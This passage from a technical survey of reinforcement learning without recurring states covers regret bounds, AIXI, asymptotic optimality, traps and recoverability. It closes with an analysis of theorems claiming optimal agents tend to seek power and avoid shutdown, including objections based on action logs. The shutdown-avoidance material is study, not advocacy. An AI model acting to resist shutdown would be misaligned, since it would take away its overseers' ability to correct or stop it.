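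Maillard, Nguyen and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, announced a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ for another algorithm, OMS. Its proof relied on the analysis of an earlier algorithm, which turned out to contain a mistake. Ortner, Pirotta and colleagues (2019), in *Regret Bounds for Learning State Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, report this and prove a bound of the same order in $T$ for a simpler algorithm, UCB-MS, which repeats three steps:

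1. For each map, compute the highest average reward that any plausible MDP allows, as UCRL2 does.
2. Choose the map with the highest such value and follow the corresponding policy until UCRL2's doubling rule calls for a new one.
3. If the rewards fall short of that value by more than UCRL2's regret bound would allow for a Markov map, remove the map from the list.

With high probability the algorithm never removes a Markov map. If it doesn't know the diameter or the number of states, it starts with a low guess for their product and doubles this when no map is left. For a list of $J$ maps, the regret is then at most of order

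$$D\,S\,\sqrt{(S_\Phi A + J)\,A\,T}$$

up to logarithms. Here $D$ and $S$ are the diameter and number of states of the Markov map, and $S_\Phi$ is the number of states needed to keep track of all the maps at once.

Suppose the list for the door contains every window from the last 0 actions to the last 10. The last 10 actions determine every shorter window, so $S_\Phi = 1{,}024$. The regret bound is then about 45 times as large as UCRL2's bound for an agent that knows the last action is enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. It takes about 2,000 times as many steps to become informative. The guarantee still has content, but it is much weaker because the agent doesn't know that the last action is enough.

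UCB-MS may never identify which map is Markov. In the door example, the map with a single state is not Markov, but an agent that uses it and always presses earns 1 per step, so the algorithm need not remove it. Putting reward ahead of identifying the Markov map seems right to me for an agent meant to maximize reward, but it means the regret bound is not evidence about the environment's structure.

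### When no candidate is Markov

Adding the full history to the list would satisfy the assumption in every environment, because the full history is a Markov map. But Ortner, Maillard and Ryabko (2014) observe in *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that this map is not very useful, because its states never recur. It also violates the theorem's other conditions, such as a finite diameter.

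Adding this map could even do harm. Every state is new under it, so the plausible MDPs always include one that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and UCB-MS would have a reason to choose this map forever. The number of visits to a state-action pair "doubles" after a single step, and a lower-than-expected reward on one step is not enough evidence for UCB-MS to remove the map.

If the list contains only approximately Markov maps, some loss is unavoidable. Ortner, Maillard and Ryabko consider maps whose errors in expected rewards and in transition probabilities are below $\varepsilon$. The best average reward in the approximate MDP differs from the true one by at most $\varepsilon(D+1)$ per step, and in some environments by more than $\varepsilon D/56$. They note that the same bounds apply to the loss from using the approximate MDP's best policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $D = 100$, the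 upper bound is a vacuous 1.01, but the loss can exceed 0.017 per step.

They also gave an algorithm that estimates each map's error as it learns, with a regret bound. Ortner, Pirotta and colleagues say the mistake behind OMS affects this result too. They think their own approach can be adapted to approximate maps but leave the details open.

### Samples that depend on each other

With approximate maps, repeated outcomes of an action in the same state may also not be independent, a problem Hutter warned about. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) show in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* how this happens when a map merges states that differ slightly.

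In their example there is only one action, and the map merges states 1 and 2 into a state $A$. State 1 leads to $B$ with probability 0.6 and state 2 leads to $B$ with probability 0.4; otherwise, both lead to $C$. $B$ leads back to state 1, and $C$ to state 2. An agent that starts in state 1 goes to $B$ with probability 0.6 the first time it leaves $A$. The second time, the probability is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. If the two outcomes were independent, both would be $B$ with probability $0.6 \times 0.52 = 0.312$. The actual probability is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, because going to $B$ the first time puts the agent back in state 1.

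Starre and colleagues point out that the 2014 regret bound for approximate maps relies on an inequality for independent samples, so it has this problem as well as the one inherited from OMS.

The repair is to compare each outcome with its probability given everything that happened before. The differences average zero at each step, whatever hidden state the agent is in, so they form what probability theorists call a martingale difference sequence. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality limits how far the sum of such a sequence can drift. After $N$ samples of an action in a merged state,

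$$\Pr(\text{error} \ge \varepsilon) \le 2^{|\bar S|}\, e^{-N\varepsilon^2/8}$$

where $|\bar S|$ is the number of merged states and the error is the sum of the absolute differences between estimated and true probabilities. The "true" probabilities are averages over the hidden states, weighted by how often the agent acted in each. For independent samples the exponent is $-N\varepsilon^2/2$, so the price of dependence is roughly four times as much data.

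With this inequality, Starre and colleagues prove that R-Max learns a nearly optimal policy in a number of steps polynomial in the number of merged states, provided the agent can never permanently lose access to a state. The policy may lose up to $3g + 2\varepsilon$, where

$$g = \tau\,\eta_R + \frac{\tau(\tau-1)}{2}\,\eta_T\,|\bar S|$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of steps over which one has to judge the optimal policy, and $\eta_R$ and $\eta_T$ are the largest differences in reward and transition probability between states that the map merges. For $\tau = 100$ and ten merged states, the guarantee allows a loss of 149 when $\eta_T$ is only 0.001, which is more than the total reward available in 100 steps. The guarantee doesn't contradict Abel's three-state chain, where R-Max never reaches the goal, because a move right has quite different effects in the two merged states, so $\eta_T$ is 1.

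### Building the map as an automaton

In *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes*, Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo (2022) do not need a list. They assume that the environment restarts from time to time and that some map with finitely many states preserves its dynamics, as in a regular decision process. The agent can then represent the map as an automaton that moves from state to state as it reads each action, observation and reward.

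The agent builds this automaton outwards from the start of an episode. It treats some states as settled and others, at the frontier, as candidates. Within the settled part, it runs an ordinary MDP learner such as R-Max. When it reaches a candidate, it acts at random until the episode ends and records what happened. Once it has enough of these endings, it compares them statistically with those from the settled states. If they match the endings from a settled state, the agent merges the candidate into that state. Otherwise the candidate becomes a settled state, with new candidates beyond it.

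The proof divides learning into stages, one for each version of the automaton. In each stage, the MDP learner either finds a nearly optimal policy or keeps reaching candidates until the agent can settle one. The bound on the number of episodes depends on how many versions there are, how many endings the agent needs to settle a candidate, and how many episodes the MDP learner needs to find a good policy or leave the settled part.

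The second of these can be very large if two states have similar futures. In the example of the sticking latch with the nearly useless light (0.51 against 0.50), when the first press leaves the door shut, the next press opens it with probability 0.803 if the light is on and 0.797 if it is off. A standard test (5 per cent significance, 80 per cent power) would need about 60,000 samples of each case to tell them apart, even though the agent gains nothing from the distinction.

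The experiments by Ronca and colleagues show the same weakness. On an 8-by-8 grid where the agent's position is missing from a fifth of its observations, their agent behaved optimally after about 500,000 episodes. It also handled corridors of length up to 64. But it did poorly in four tasks whose states were hard to distinguish, and never converged in some versions of two of them. They also compared their method with another automaton-based method, which relies on local search, and each failed to converge on the other's tasks.

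### Hidden states that leave traces

Learning in a POMDP can take on the order of $A^H$ episodes. The combination lock discussed earlier takes this many because its observations reveal nothing about the hidden state. Much recent theory is about finding conditions that exclude such cases.

Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, require the observations to be weakly revealing. Write the observation probabilities as a matrix $\mathbb{O}$ with one column for each hidden state. The condition is that at every step, for some $\alpha > 0$,

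$$\|\mathbb{O}\,x\|_2 \ge \alpha\,\|x\|_2 \quad \text{for every vector } x$$

Under this condition, two different beliefs about the hidden state always predict noticeably different observations. If the latch's light were the only observation, $\alpha$ would be about 0.69 for the informative light and 0.01 for the nearly useless one. On the combination lock, the good and bad states produce the same observation, so $\alpha$ is 0 and the condition fails. If there are more hidden states than observations, the condition cannot hold for single observations, but a version that uses several future observations still can.

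In each round, their algorithm keeps every POMDP that explains the data almost as well as the best one, then follows the optimal policy of the most promising. It finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in a number of episodes polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and observations, the episode length, $1/\alpha$ and $1/\varepsilon$. This bounds the data needed but not the computation, because each round requires planning in a POMDP, which is hard. Liu and colleagues mention a much faster planning algorithm by Golowich and colleagues for nearly the same condition, but it assumes that the model is known.

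Another condition, $m$-step decodability, concerns the past instead and requires that the last $m$ steps of a POMDP always determine its hidden state. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (2022) shows that an agent can then treat the window of recent steps as the state of an MDP, and that an optimal policy for this MDP is optimal for the POMDP. Standard MDP algorithms need on the order of $HWA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where $W$ is the number of possible windows. $W$ is enormous when there are many possible observations, but *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) cites a bound that replaces $W$ with a polynomial in the number of hidden states, $A^m$ and the complexity of a class of candidate value functions.

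The factor $A^m$ can't be removed, because some $m$-step decodable problems need at least on the order of $A^m/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 100,000 episodes for $m = 10$ and 100 billion for $m = 30$, ignoring constants. Decodability therefore helps only if the agent's memory can be much shorter than the episode. It also excludes some easy problems, such as the sticking latch. After a press that leaves the door shut, the last step determines the agent's belief exactly, but the agent still can't be certain about the latch, so the problem is not decodable for any $m$.

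Seeing part of the hidden state does not, in general, make efficient learning possible. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information*, study agents that can look up only some components of the state at each step. In the worst case, such an agent still needs on the order of $A^{H-1}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, even if it looks up different components at different steps. This could happen if the state contained two random bits, redrawn at every step, that agree only when the agent is on the right path, because seeing just one of them at each step tells the agent nothing about its path. Shi and colleagues find efficient algorithms for two special cases. In one, the agent also receives noisy information about the components it did not look up. In the other, the components change independently and the agent is restricted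 in how it may adapt its queries.

### Testing whether a summary is Markov

One might apply Szepesvári's test to data instead of assuming that a summary is Markov. In the door example, an agent whose summary is only "the door is shut" can sort its presses by the action before each one. After a few dozen presses, it will see that the action before a press determines whether the press works.

This test succeeds because the agent knew what to sort by. Maillard, Munos and Ryabko point out that a statistical test needs an alternative hypothesis, for example that the last $K$ steps are enough. With two actions and $K = 20$, there are about a million possible action sequences to compare. Without any such limit, the next outcome might depend on something that happened a thousand steps ago, or on a pattern nobody has thought of. Passing a test therefore rules out only the kinds of dependence it covers,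 under the policies the agent tried. BLB and UCB-MS test rewards instead, so a wrong map that escapes detection does no harm as long as the agent earns enough reward using it.

Some false claims about a summary cannot be tested from experience. In the environment that fixes a reward for each history and action in advance by coin toss, an agent in a single unbroken run sees each of these rewards at most once, so whatever it does, the rewards are indistinguishable from fresh coin tosses. A map with a single state fits these data perfectly, even though the history and action determine every reward.

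An agent can't refute from experience the claim that the full history is a Markov state either, because a refutation would need two different pasts that share a state, and here every past is a separate state. If the environment restarts, the same short history can recur with different frequencies of what follows, but the agent can always extend the record to include earlier episodes. The claim is false in Newcomb's problem, and an experimenter could detect this by giving two agents the same history and different policies. An agent in a single run can't detect it, because it follows only one policy after each history and sees only one outcome.

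## Guarantees for arbitrary environments without repeated states

The methods for learning a state map all look for states that recur. Another line of theory starts from the history and doesn't need repeated states. It assumes little more than that some program could compute the environment's probabilities, and the aim is to find guarantees that still hold.

### AIXI and Pareto optimality

The best-known agent in this theory is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI starts with a prior probability for every computable environment, typically proportional to $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as its history grows and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under the resulting mixture. No program can compute AIXI exactly. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*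 (2012) calls AIXI optimal partly because it is Pareto optimal.

But every other policy is also Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. Suppose some rival does at least as well as a policy $\pi$ in every computable environment, and better in one. The two must then choose different actions after some history $h$ that both can reach. Now take an environment that replays the observations and rewards in $h$, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The policy $\pi$ does better than the rival there, which contradicts the assumption. This "buddy environment" is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only has to contain one history and one action.

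Any advantage, however small, is enough to make $\pi$ Pareto optimal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the advantage is about 1.35 if the policies first differ at step 20, and less than a hundred-millionth if they first differ at step 200.

The guarantee is vacuous because its conclusion is true of every agent. Q-learning's convergence theorem fails because histories never recur, but that is not the reason here. Each buddy environment is a POMDP with finitely many hidden states, and the proof works for any class that contains all the buddy environments.

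Another possible guarantee is good performance on average over all environments, weighted by the prior. AIXI is the best agent by this measure if the weights come from its own prior. But Leike and Hutter show that the prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy. Take the version of the door from earlier sections where waiting also gives a reward of 0.6, while always pressing would earn 1 per step. Suppose the agent initially assigns 99 per cent probability to an environment that matches the rest of its mixture until the first press, then gives no reward ever again. Waiting never produces evidence against this environment, so on a scale where the largest possible return is 1, a press has an expected value of at most 0.01. The agent waits as long as it expects more than that from waiting. Since waiting keeps earning 0.6, the agent can wait forever.

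This "dogmatic" prior still gives every computable environment some probability. AIXI also keeps one guarantee, that its predictions about its own policy become accurate. The agent at the door learns the reward for waiting but never the reward for pressing. Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural but know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one.

### A choice between two doors

The dogmatic agent avoids a trap that does not exist, but real traps are harder to deal with. Suppose an agent has to go through one of two identical doors and can never come back. Behind one door it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and behind the other it receives nothing. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* contains the same example, with heaven and hell in place of the two rooms.

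Let $q$ be the probability that the agent goes left. Its expected regret after $T$ steps is $(1-q)T$ if the reward is on the left and $qT$ if it is on the right. These sum to $T$, so the expected regret is at least $T/2$ in at least one of the two environments. No learning algorithm can improve on this, because the agent observes nothing informative until after it has made the only decision that matters.

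Each of these environments is an MDP with three visible states, so the problem doesn't come from using the history as the state, and no summary of the past will solve it.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes the two usual ways around traps. One is to assume there are none. The other is to divide time into episodes, so that a fatal mistake spoils only one of them, or to leave losses from past mistakes out of the regret. Kosoy notes that algorithms with guarantees of the second kind for sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable for an agent that controls a spacecraft or performs surgery.

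### Doing as well as possible from here on

A weaker standard compares the agent with the best policy from its current position instead of from the start. Let $V^\pi(h)$ be the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ after history $h$, divided by the largest possible return so that it lies between 0 and 1, and let $V^*(h)$ be the highest value any policy can achieve. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a class,

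$$V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t) \to 0$$

and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap goes to 0:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\,V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t)\,\right] \to 0$$

An agent that meets only the weak standard can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time they take up shrinks to zero.

Neither definition requires a state to recur, since each term compares two possible futures of a single history. At the original door, which gives a reward only for two presses in a row, an agent that always waits fails both definitions because its gap stays at 0.9. At the two identical doors, however, every agent meets both definitions after one step, including the agent that will never receive a reward. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and say that it seems unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps.

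They also show that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, for any computable discount function. Suppose going up gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives none. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop going down for long stretches. But in another computable environment, a long enough stretch of going down leads to a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The agent never goes down long enough to discover this, so its value stays at least 1/4 below the best possible.

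Weak optimality is achievable with the usual discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps a list of environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step $n$, with probability $1/n$, it also starts a burst of $\log n$ random actions. These bursts take up only about 100 of the first million steps, but they grow longer, so the agent eventually tries every sequence of any fixed length. The policy is not computable. Even weak optimality is impossible if the agent's planning horizon grows in proportion to its age, as with discount weights of $1/(k(k+1))$ at step $k$. Exploring far enough ahead would then take up a fixed share of the agent's steps.

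Agents that randomise can do better. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves strong optimality for Inq, an agent with a bounded horizon. Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Its exploration dies out because there is only a finite amount to learn.

### Trying everything

An agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal everywhere will also explore the traps, provided that the actual environment never gives it a way to get near-maximal reward forever. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves this.

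They first show that a strongly optimal agent tries every computable course of action infinitely often in any situation that comes up infinitely often. A situation here is any set of histories that a program can recognise, such as "standing at the edge of a cliff", so it can recur even though no single history does. Suppose the agent tries some computable course of action only seven times in a situation that keeps coming up. Another computable environment is identical until the eighth attempt, which brings maximal reward forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so it is not optimal there. To be optimal in every computable environment, it has to make the eighth attempt and, by the same argument, every later one.

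Suppose that each attempt destroys the agent with a probability of at least 1 per cent. After 500 attempts, its chance of survival is at most 0.7 per cent, and this chance tends to 0 as the attempts continue. By the general theorem, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible when the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to bring it about with more than a negligible chance. An agent that can no longer destroy itself in this sense has usually lost much of its power to act, so Cohen and colleagues say that the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. They prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents.

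AIXI avoids this outcome because it can stop exploring. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, though the change may never happen. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying it. If it fails at step 100, another attempt has an expected value of at most 0.46, so a Bayesian agent gives up. This seems reasonable, as Cohen and colleagues say, but the agent may then never find the better action. Whether its caution is wise depends on its prior. The dogmatic agent at the door, for example, had no good reason to be cautious.

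### Recovering value instead of states

A regret bound needs an assumption that rules out traps. The usual conditions, such as a finite diameter, require the agent to be able to return to particular states, which is impossible in a history MDP. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) points out that the agent only needs to be able to get back to high rewards from whatever state it is in.

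Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, turn this idea into a condition called recoverability:

$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[V^*(h_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[V^*(h_t)\right]\;\right| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

The first term is the value still available at time $t$ to an agent that has followed the optimal policy $\pi^*$ until then. The second is the value still available to an agent that has followed some other policy $\pi$ and switches to the optimal one at time $t$. The condition requires the difference to vanish even for the worst $\pi$.

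Unrolling an environment, which means adding a record of the past to the state, makes the diameter infinite but leaves recoverability unchanged. Every policy earns what it did before, so the value that remains after each history is also the same.

The discount function matters a good deal here. At the original door, an agent that has just waited has to make one press without reward, so its gap is the weight of one step relative to all future steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is always 0.1, and the door fails the condition. Leike and colleagues explain that a constant horizon makes recoverability very demanding, because the environment must then allow faster and faster recovery. They suggest weights of $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ as an alternative, which make the horizon grow roughly as $\sqrt{t}$. One step then matters less and less:

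| Environment | Diameter, small state | Diameter, full history | Gap with $\gamma = 0.9$ | Gap at step 10,000, growing horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door that pays for two presses | 1 | infinite | 0.1 | about 0.005 |
| Two identical doors | infinite | infinite | 1 | 1 |

With a growing horizon, recoverability distinguishes the harmless environment from the trap, whichever description we use. More generally, any finite POMDP whose hidden states communicate is recoverable in this setting.

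Leike and colleagues prove that if the environment is recoverable and the discount function is suitable, regret grows more slowly than $T$ for every agent whose expected gap $V^* - V^\pi$ goes to 0. One such agent uses Thompson sampling. It draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows that environment's optimal policy for one planning horizon, then draws again. The theorem covers any countable class of environments and does not require Markov states.

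The guarantee has content in the limit, but it doesn't bound how quickly the regret per step becomes small. That might take a thousand steps or $10^{30}$, so the guarantee gives no regret bound for any actual run. Leike and colleagues think that concrete rates are probably impossible for classes this large.

Without recoverability, even the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret. Suppose an agent can either receive 0.6 at every step forever or receive 1 for ten steps and then nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the second option has a normalized discounted value of 0.65, compared with 0.6 for the first, so the agent takes it. After a million steps it has collected a total reward of 10, while the first option would have given it 600,000.

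### Regret bounds when mistakes cannot be undone

Cohen and Kosoy also disagreed about whether regret bounds are a sensible goal for a very capable agent. Cohen thought they were unrealistic unless the agent asked an optimal teacher about every action, which would make the agent useless. He argued that no action in the real world is recoverable, so whenever the agent chooses for itself, we cannot be sure the choice is optimal.

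Kosoy replied that a bound relative to the agent's own beliefs requires only some actions to be approximately recoverable, which is true of the real world. A theory of irreversible actions would probably still lead to conditions resembling regret bounds. A bound for the case where every action is recoverable is also a useful test, because an algorithm that fails even there is not a serious candidate.

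Cohen's premise is true of histories, since an agent can't erase anything it has done. But regret depends on lost value, and most ordinary mistakes lose little, so Kosoy seems to be right on this point. Cohen's objection still applies to the few decisions that permanently destroy value, and both Cohen and Kosoy turned to outside help for those.

In Kosoy's delegative setting, the agent may hand any decision to an advisor, who never enters a trap and takes the best action with at least some small probability. If the agent has a finite list of possible finite MDPs, its total regret is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$, and it delegates about $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ times. For a horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ of a million steps, this means about 32,000 units of reward and 32 requests for help, ignoring constants. So the agent can learn from a suboptimal advisor without asking about every action. The constants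 are large, though. With ten possible MDPs, two actions and an advisor who takes the best action a tenth of the time, the regret bound is informative only for horizons above about 28 million steps, even if we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee for general computable environments. It explores by letting a mentor choose its actions, and it defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. If its horizon is bounded, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to 0. This guarantee requires neither recurring states nor recoverability. However, it doesn't ensure that the agent will outperform the mentor, and the exploration is only as safe as the mentor.

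### Judging an agent by the situations it met

Bowling and Elelimy propose dropping the comparison with an optimal policy. They treat each history an agent reaches as the start of a new environment and evaluate the agent on the environments it actually encountered. Their criterion, hindsight rationality, comes from the theory of repeated games.

Their agent sorts histories into finitely many agent states, which need not be Markov. A learning rule $\sigma$ chooses, after each history, a policy that maps these states to actions. A deviation $\phi$ is a systematic change to the policies that $\sigma$ chooses, such as "replace them all with *always press*". The deviation regret over $T$ steps is

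$$\rho_T(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\,W_H(h_t, \phi(\sigma)) - W_H(h_t, \sigma)\,\Big]$$

where $W_H(h, \sigma)$ is the expected discounted return, counted from history $h$ up to a horizon of $H$ steps, of an agent that uses the learning rule $\sigma$. The horizon is long enough for later rewards to be negligible. The first term is what the agent would get by applying the deviation from history $h_t$ onwards, and the second is what it can expect if it carries on as it is. An agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if the regret for each of them goes to 0.

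With the original door, an agent that always waits has a deviation regret that stays at 9 against "always press", because from every history it reaches, pressing would return 9 and waiting returns 0. This agent fails the criterion, while an agent that learns to press passes. The criterion therefore distinguishes between the two agents even though no history occurs twice.

One objection is that nobody can observe what a deviation would have earned. Bowling and Elelimy answer that an agent that randomises enough can estimate this by reweighting its actual rewards, as is common in bandit problems. A second objection is that an agent that had deviated all along would have met different histories. They accept this and deliberately measure the deviation only from the histories that did occur.

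Bowling and Elelimy also concede that deviation regret does not rank agents. Suppose that behind the good door, pressing gives a reward of 1 and waiting gives 0.9. An agent that always waits there has a deviation regret of about 1, since it could get 10 instead of 9. An agent behind the bad door could have gained 10 by acting differently at the first step, but nothing by doing so later, so its regret is $10/T$, which vanishes as $T$ grows. The second agent is therefore hindsight rational even though it receives nothing, while the first, which receives 0.9 at every step, is not. They say that the criterion is best for judging whether an agent adapts well to its circumstances, and that benchmarks may still have to use expected return.

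The criterion doesn't make exploration safe either. If an agent stopped trying one of its fixed policies, some environment would reward only that policy from then on, and the regret would not vanish. An agent that is hindsight rational in every environment must therefore keep trying every one of its fixed policies, much like the agents that Cohen and colleagues studied. It has far fewer things to try than they do, because it only has to compete with fixed policies over its own agent states. Bowling and Elelimy leave the design of such agents to future work.

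Behdin and colleagues make the practical case for agents of this kind in their 2026 position paper. They argue that a deployed system should keep learning if it still receives a reward signal and the world is too complex for it to have found an optimal policy in training. A program that has solved checkers doesn't need to keep learning, but such a system will face changes caused by its own actions and by outside events, as well as situations that never came up in training. Its designers' goals may also change.

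One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers update the policy every one and a half to two hours, using users' reactions. Over time, the system showed 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Another example is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers with riders using a method that learns as it operates. Behdin and colleagues report over 30 million dollars in additional yearly revenue.

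Both systems improved without returning to an earlier history. But lost value is easy to recover in these environments, because a bad suggestion wastes only a moment of a programmer's time and a bad match adds only a few minutes of driving. Even so, Lyft ran extensive experiments to check the system's safety and performance before using it worldwide.

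## Theorems about power-seeking and the choice of state

The guarantees discussed so far are about how much reward an agent collects. Other theorems are meant to predict what optimal agents would do when nobody knows their rewards. They formalise instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would find some of the same things useful, such as staying switched on. These theorems work by counting reward functions, so their conclusions depend on which states a reward function can distinguish.

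### How to count reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study finite MDPs where the reward depends only on the state. They define the power of a state as an average over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best expected return from state $s$ under reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can't change, and the factor in front turns the discounted sum into an average per step. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the expected value of the larger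 of the two rewards.

These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If only the shutdown state ever carries a reward, it has the most power. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and permute it, assigning the same numbers to the states in every possible order. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* illustrates this with a Pac-Man game that ends when a ghost catches the player or the player gets a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. Two give the 10 to the ghost, so the other four favour survival. The same is true of any three different numbers.

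The theorem compares two actions, $a$ and $b$, in the same state. Suppose that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns everything the agent could do after $b$ into something it could do after $a$, and that the agent can reach the states beyond these two actions only by taking one of them. Then, for any reward function, at least as many permuted versions make only $a$ optimal as make only $b$ optimal. The proof exchanges the rewards of the paired states, which turns any reward function that makes only $b$ optimal into one that makes only $a$ optimal. Different reward functions remain different after the exchange, so the first kind cannot outnumber the second.

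The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their long-run average reward, so only the states where the agent ends up matter. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. If there are at least two other states where it could stay forever, most permuted rewards favour avoiding shutdown.

Optimal policies can, however, move to states with less power. The commenter Ofer described a state where the agent can stay forever or leave for one of four states that it can never leave again. With independent uniform rewards and $\gamma$ close to 1, the first state has a power of 5/6 and the others 1/2. One of the other four has the highest reward in four-fifths of the permutations of the rewards, so the optimal policy gives up power for most reward functions. Turner agreed, and pointed out that the theorem about average reward correctly predicts that agents tend to end up in the larger set of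 final states.

### Adding an action log

Ofer also raised the unrolling objection that the student's blog illustrated at the start. In a deterministic environment, adding a log of past actions to the state turns the state graph into a regular tree. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the future is statistically the same from every state in the tree, so all states have equal power.

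A small example shows how much this matters. An agent first chooses whether to shut down or stay on, and five more steps follow, with two possible actions at each. While the agent is on, it sees a red or a green light, depending on its action. After a shutdown it sees no light, whatever it does. The final state then lasts forever, and the agent maximises its average reward. The power figures assume independent uniform rewards, and the last column assumes that all the final rewards are different:

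| What the state records | Final states after shutdown | Final states after staying on | Power after shutdown / staying on | Permuted rewards that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last observation and step number | 1 | 2 | 0.50 / 0.67 | 67% |
| All observations | 1 | 32 | 0.50 / 0.97 | 97% |
| All observations and actions | 32 | 32 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 50% |

Recording observations strengthens the tendency to stay on, because there are $2^5 = 32$ possible sequences of coloured lights and only one of darkness. If actions are recorded too, the agent can still produce 32 different logs after a shutdown, although its actions no longer do anything. The theorem still holds, but it applies in both directions because each side contains a relabelled copy of the other, so it predicts a tie between staying on and shutting down.

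The second row gives the maximum number of observation histories. The actual number can be lower, because different actions may look the same to the agent. The original door opens only after two presses in a row, and the agent sees only whether it opened. Five steps that begin after a wait can therefore produce 12 observation histories instead of 32. If shutdown has its own visible signal, staying on is better under 12 out of 13 permutations, or 92 per cent.

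Turner found the same pattern for deterministic environments in general. Convergence is strong for utility functions over observation histories, moderate for rewards over states, and absent for utility functions over histories of actions and observations. He wrote that optimal behaviour in the last case will tend to look like "random twitching".

He expected no interesting tendency in stochastic environments either, although what the theorems imply there depends on the details. Suppose only one step follows the choice, and a coin toss decides the colour of the light. After a shutdown, the agent can choose between two action-observation histories with certainty. After staying on, each action leads to one of two histories with equal probability. If utilities are independent and uniform, the best available option is worth 0.67 on average after shutdown and 0.62 after staying on, so shutdown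 gives more power. But if only one of the six histories has any value, staying on is better under four of the six permutations.

### A log that outlives the agent

Turner replied that the action log in this objection is unlike any physical record, because it keeps recording the agent's choices after the agent has been destroyed. A security camera also records what a robot does, but a destroyed robot can no longer affect the recording. The example supports him, because if the log stops at shutdown, only one history remains on the shutdown side, and the share of permutations that favour staying on returns to 97 per cent.

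The history MDP always contains the kind of log Ofer needs, because the agent formally chooses an action at every step, even if the action has no effect. Ofer also suggested a physical version in which the robot is locked in a box instead of being destroyed, and can't influence anything outside. It can still move around inside, and a full description of the world would include its movements. If the box is small enough, being locked in it is practically the same as being shut down.

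Whether shutdown removes the robot's options depends on whether its goals could include what happens in the box. If its goals concern only the outside world, the locked-up robot has one outcome left. It has as many outcomes as before if every arrangement of objects inside the box can have its own independent reward.

### Who decides what the states are

Turner also replied with his earlier point about Pac-Man's game-over screen, that a modeller can't split one screen into many at will because the agent's architecture and the world determine the states.

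This answers the objection for Pac-Man, but some agents, such as language models, do receive their own past actions as input. Ofer asked whether the state of a sales chatbot includes messages it sends after the customer has closed the browser. If it does, all states have equal power. Turner accepted this and concluded that most reward functions in that environment do not favour any particular kind of text.

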